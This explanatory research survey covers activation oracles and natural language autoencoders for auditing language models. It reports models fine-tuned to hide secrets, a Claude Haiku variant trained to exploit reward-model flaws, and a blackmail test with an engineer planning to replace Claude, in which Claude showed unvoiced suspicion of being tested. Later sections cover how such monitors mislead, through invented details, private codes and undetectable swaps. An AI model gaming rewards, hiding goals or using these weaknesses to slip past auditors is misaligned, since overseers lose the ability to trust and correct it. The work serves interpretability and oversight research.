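An oracle is most useful if it can report something that the text does not contain. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Some versions of Gemma-2-9B gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never said it. An oracle trained only on the original Gemma named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a version of Llama-3.3-70B that secretly followed coded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method of this type scored 52%. Methods that only query the model, such as having it complete a sentence that begins "The secret is", did better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

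In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people. They gave each model only a name, then asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. Oracles for the open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, up from 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 35% of the time. The facts were not in the prompt, so the oracles must have read some of them from the activations.

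In related work from November 2025, Li and colleagues trained models to explain parts of their own computation, such as what a feature represents or how activation patching would affect the output. According to Karvonen and colleagues, models explained their own computations better than a different model could. Researchers can check a claim about patching by running the patch.

### Reading the activation or guessing

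A verbaliser might answer a question about a film review by recovering the review's words from the activations and working out the answer from them. The answer would then contain no information beyond what was in the review. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. According to Denamganaï's summary of their findings in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), existing benchmarks for verbalisers could be solved from the transcript alone, and verbalisers often reported facts from their own training rather than facts the other model had learned.

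The test with invented people comes from the same work. Neither the prompt nor the verbaliser's training contains the answers, and the earlier verbalisers did not do significantly better than chance. Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of this test because the original data were not public, and their 14% comes from that version. For most other questions, an oracle's score means little unless it is compared with the score of a model that only reads the transcript.

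Readers can't tell from an oracle's tone whether it is guessing. Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low, because they aren't trained to express doubt. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a model's answer to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. They suggest that such inventions are hard to spot because the oracle can build a plausible story around the question. They trained their oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

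Oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor might expect to do best with an oracle trained on activations from the very model under suspicion. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf", and compared three kinds of oracle. For versions that gave hints and had no other fine-tuning data, the results were:

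| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the hidden word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen | 94% | 99% |
| A version hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A version hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The 94% is not comparable with Karvonen and colleagues' 21%, because they used a different model, more words and different prompts. The gaps were smaller for versions trained to refuse all questions about the word.

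Simple classifiers could still find the hidden word in the activations of the oracle that failed to name it, so the information reached the oracle but did not appear in its answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word's trace because the trace was present in every training example and so never helped distinguish one correct answer from another. Whatever the cause, an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

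### From activation to text and back

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know, and for most activations, nobody knows the correct description. Natural language autoencoders avoid this problem by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

A verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z of a few short paragraphs. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the text and produces an activation R(z). Both start as copies of the model under study, and training minimises the average of

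‖h − R(z)‖².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always producing h̄ gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The versions for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

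The reconstructor learns by regression, with each step moving R(z) closer to h. The verbaliser uses reinforcement learning because its output is a series of discrete word choices. It generates several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

This objective does not require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into gibberish while the score improved. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads the text before each activation and imagines what a model would be thinking at that point. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to this style. The descriptions start out as one model's guesses about what another might be thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

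### Editing a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out whether the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line, the researchers took the activation at the line break. The description of that activation mentioned a rabbit many times, including as the likely end of the verse. It also quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

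They then tested the description by changing it:

1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" throughout.
2. The reconstructor turned both the original and the edited description into activations.
3. They subtracted one from the other to get a direction Δ.
4. They changed Opus's activation at the line break from h to h + α‖h‖Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the strength, and let it write the second line.

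Opus now wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". With a large enough α, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Completely replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus.

This is good evidence that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme. It provides no evidence about the white jacket, because the subtraction largely cancels whatever the two descriptions share. The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the change may have made Opus more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan.

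A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting change to Opus's activations, Opus gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change. However, Opus's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

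### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders to audit models before release. In one simulated test, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and it could use this to blackmail the engineer. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But the verbaliser's output included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

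Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this was by describing the activations at 50 random positions in each conversation and flagging the conversation if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding were flagged, although Claude never voiced suspicion in any of these tests. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations. Ten of 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test.

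The percentages rise with the number of positions sampled. If 1% of a conversation's descriptions mention a test, sampling 50 gives about a 39% chance of a flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), while sampling ten gives about 10%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare conditions. In the blackmail test, flags were less frequent than Claude's explicit statements that it was in a test.

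The researchers could not directly check what Claude believed, so they tested whether the rates moved in the expected direction. Rewriting 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests lowered the rates or left them unchanged. Adding to the activations a direction associated with being tested raised the rates, and subtracting it lowered them.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the results would be the same if the activations encoded only that a prompt looked artificial. This is a fair criticism of the comparisons between prompts, but it is weaker against the experiment with the added direction, because the researchers obtained that direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. Even so, a model could represent the idea of a test without believing that it was being tested.

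Anthropic also tried the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its replies. This hidden motive led to odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor without access to the training data found the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

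### What the developers warn about

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that verbalisers make false claims about the text "at a substantial rate", and that this rate stayed about the same throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

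The researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding by another method. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before the reply began. This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. This confirmed the hypothesis, so the conclusion did not depend on the verbaliser being right.

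Šekrst and Geld point out that this advice works less well for a production model's hidden goals or unspoken beliefs, which auditors most want to find, because these may leave nothing comparable to check.

### Identifying and describing

Suppose a spy agency's file mentions "the Baker, a loyal agent". Anyone with the agency's list of code names can identify the right person, even if that person has never baked anything and is a traitor.

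The reconstructor needs a text that identifies the right activation, but that text can still be wrong about what the activation does. In Šekrst and Geld's example, an activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the description also includes the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the two words are enough to rebuild the activation, deleting this claim does not lower the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might also lower the score very little. An intervention could distinguish the two claims, because suppressing an activation that softens bad news should make the reply blunter.

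Changing the words in the rabbit edit changed Opus's behaviour, which might seem to answer this objection. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit shows only that the words select a particular activation. The evidence about what the activation does came from watching Opus write, not from the rebuilding score. They are right, and the example also shows that a description can be well supported when researchers take the extra step of intervening. Their argument limits what the score can prove but does not show how often descriptions are false.

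In a related result, Denamganaï proves that no score based only on the round trip can detect when the verbaliser swaps two words and the reconstructor swaps them back. For example, the verbaliser might write "loyal" wherever it would have written "disloyal", and vice versa. If the reconstructor reverses the swap before it rebuilds each activation, the rebuilt activations and the score stay the same, but the descriptions mislead readers.

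Denamganaï describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner which shows that something similar can happen in practice. They began one verbaliser's training with implausible descriptions. Its final FVE was 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a standard verbaliser, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard verbaliser's.

### Flipping one claim at a time

How much a false claim affects the score is something researchers can measure. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took 1,517 specific claims from a published verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B, changed each one to a false alternative, and rebuilt the activation from the altered text. With r as the similarity between the rebuilt and original activations, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the effect of a claim is

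r(description) − r(description with the claim changed).

The complete descriptions had an average r of 0.84, but only about 2% of their claims had an effect above 0.05. The other 98% could have been different without changing the score much.

The 2% is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a related check, Dingeto could detect a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even if the main test missed claims at the same rate, the true share would be only 7% or 8%. Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly affected the score, while blanking the content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general subject.

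Many of the details may not have been in the activation. Simple classifiers recovered specific facts from it about a third as accurately as they recovered the general subject. The verbaliser may therefore be getting the theme right but generating details that the activation doesn't contain, which fits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that themes are more reliable than details.

Dingeto found a different fault in small artificial models where every fact was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording to rebuild the activation. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of this wording. The evidence for such codes in larger models is weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only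 slightly. Denamganaï found no sign that private conventions helped the Qwen pair, and mixed evidence for a Gemma pair.

### Can a reader tell a true account from a false one?

Denamganaï tested whether descriptions of activations help a reader choose between competing accounts of a conversation. A language model wrote a short true account of one aspect of a conversation, then up to eight alternatives that each changed one or two details. Another model read a verbaliser's description of one activation and picked the account that best fitted it. The score was roughly the share of alternatives that the true account beat.

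False accounts can sometimes be spotted without any information about the conversation, so Denamganaï repeated the test with descriptions from the wrong conversation and used that score as the baseline. The gain is the improvement over this baseline as a share of the largest improvement possible, as with Mayne and colleagues' NSG. It was (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563), or about 12%, for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. Using the transcript instead gave a gain of 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better at identifying which of several conversations an account came from than at describing the conversation's details, with an identification score of 0.857 for Qwen.

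An activation oracle for Gemma gave a gain of 19%. Denamganaï asked it only to "Describe this text", but its developers did not train it that way, so specific questions might have produced a larger gain.

An auditor can get facts about a conversation by reading the transcript. A verbaliser would add more if it could report something the transcript does not settle, such as whether a planted hint caused an answer. Denamganaï gave both models multiple-choice questions with and without hints, and had them answer without written reasoning. A simple classifier could partly predict, from the activation just before the answer, whether the hint had changed the answer. Given one answer that a hint had changed and one that a hint had not, the classifier picked out the changed one 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing.

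None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The verbalisers therefore left out information that was in the activations and that an auditor would want. Denamganaï read only one position in each prompt, so descriptions of other positions might have mentioned the hint.

### Attempts at repair

An obvious remedy is to reward the verbaliser for true claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this for Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original text, some possible continuations and the verbaliser's descriptions, and scored each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy. With s as this score, the reward became

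−‖h − R(z)‖² + β(s − 5)/4,

where β sets how much accuracy counts.

When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, one text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbaliser wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised one described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is safer but less informative. They therefore trained for 500 rounds without the reward and added it only for a final 50. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate and the descriptions only slightly vaguer, but the verbaliser became less likely to report a concept planted in the activations.

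The judge could check claims only against text and was told to ignore claims about the model's inner state. A statement such as "the model suspects a test" therefore had no effect on the reward, whether or not it was true. The training may indirectly make such statements more accurate, but nobody has shown this. Readers who notice fewer errors about the text might still come to trust claims about the model's inner state more.

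Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbaliser both activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. This improved results on most of their tests, but not on judging whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. In *Would this change your answer?*, natural language autoencoders were no better than the transcript alone for predicting the effects of changing a prompt. Denamganaï's classifier shows that activations sometimes do contain such information, at least for simple hints, so the verbaliser's training may be part of the problem.

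Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbaliser for claims that affected the rebuilt activation. It learned to arrange its sentences differently, and its individual claims mattered no more than before. Dingeto then changed the model under study instead. During that model's training, simple classifiers try to read chosen facts from its activations, and the model minimises

language-modelling error + w × classifier error,

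where w sets how much the classifiers count. This encourages the model to keep those facts in a form that is easy to read. An auditor can later train a new classifier and use it to check what a verbaliser claims.

On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the chosen facts were which words had appeared in the recent text. The share of claims about these facts that were true rose from 6% to about 45%. A new classifier ranked a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the special training. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, so it would not reveal a motive that nobody had thought to list. It also shows only what the model stores, and altering the activations that held the chosen facts barely affected the model's behaviour.

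Verbalisers can still reveal information that a model does not report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group, native language or historical period, using 32 wordings of the question. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Given only the text, Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the verbaliser for this task.

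The descriptions became more informative about a text's historical period for about the first 100 rounds of training, then less informative, even as the rebuilding score continued to rise.
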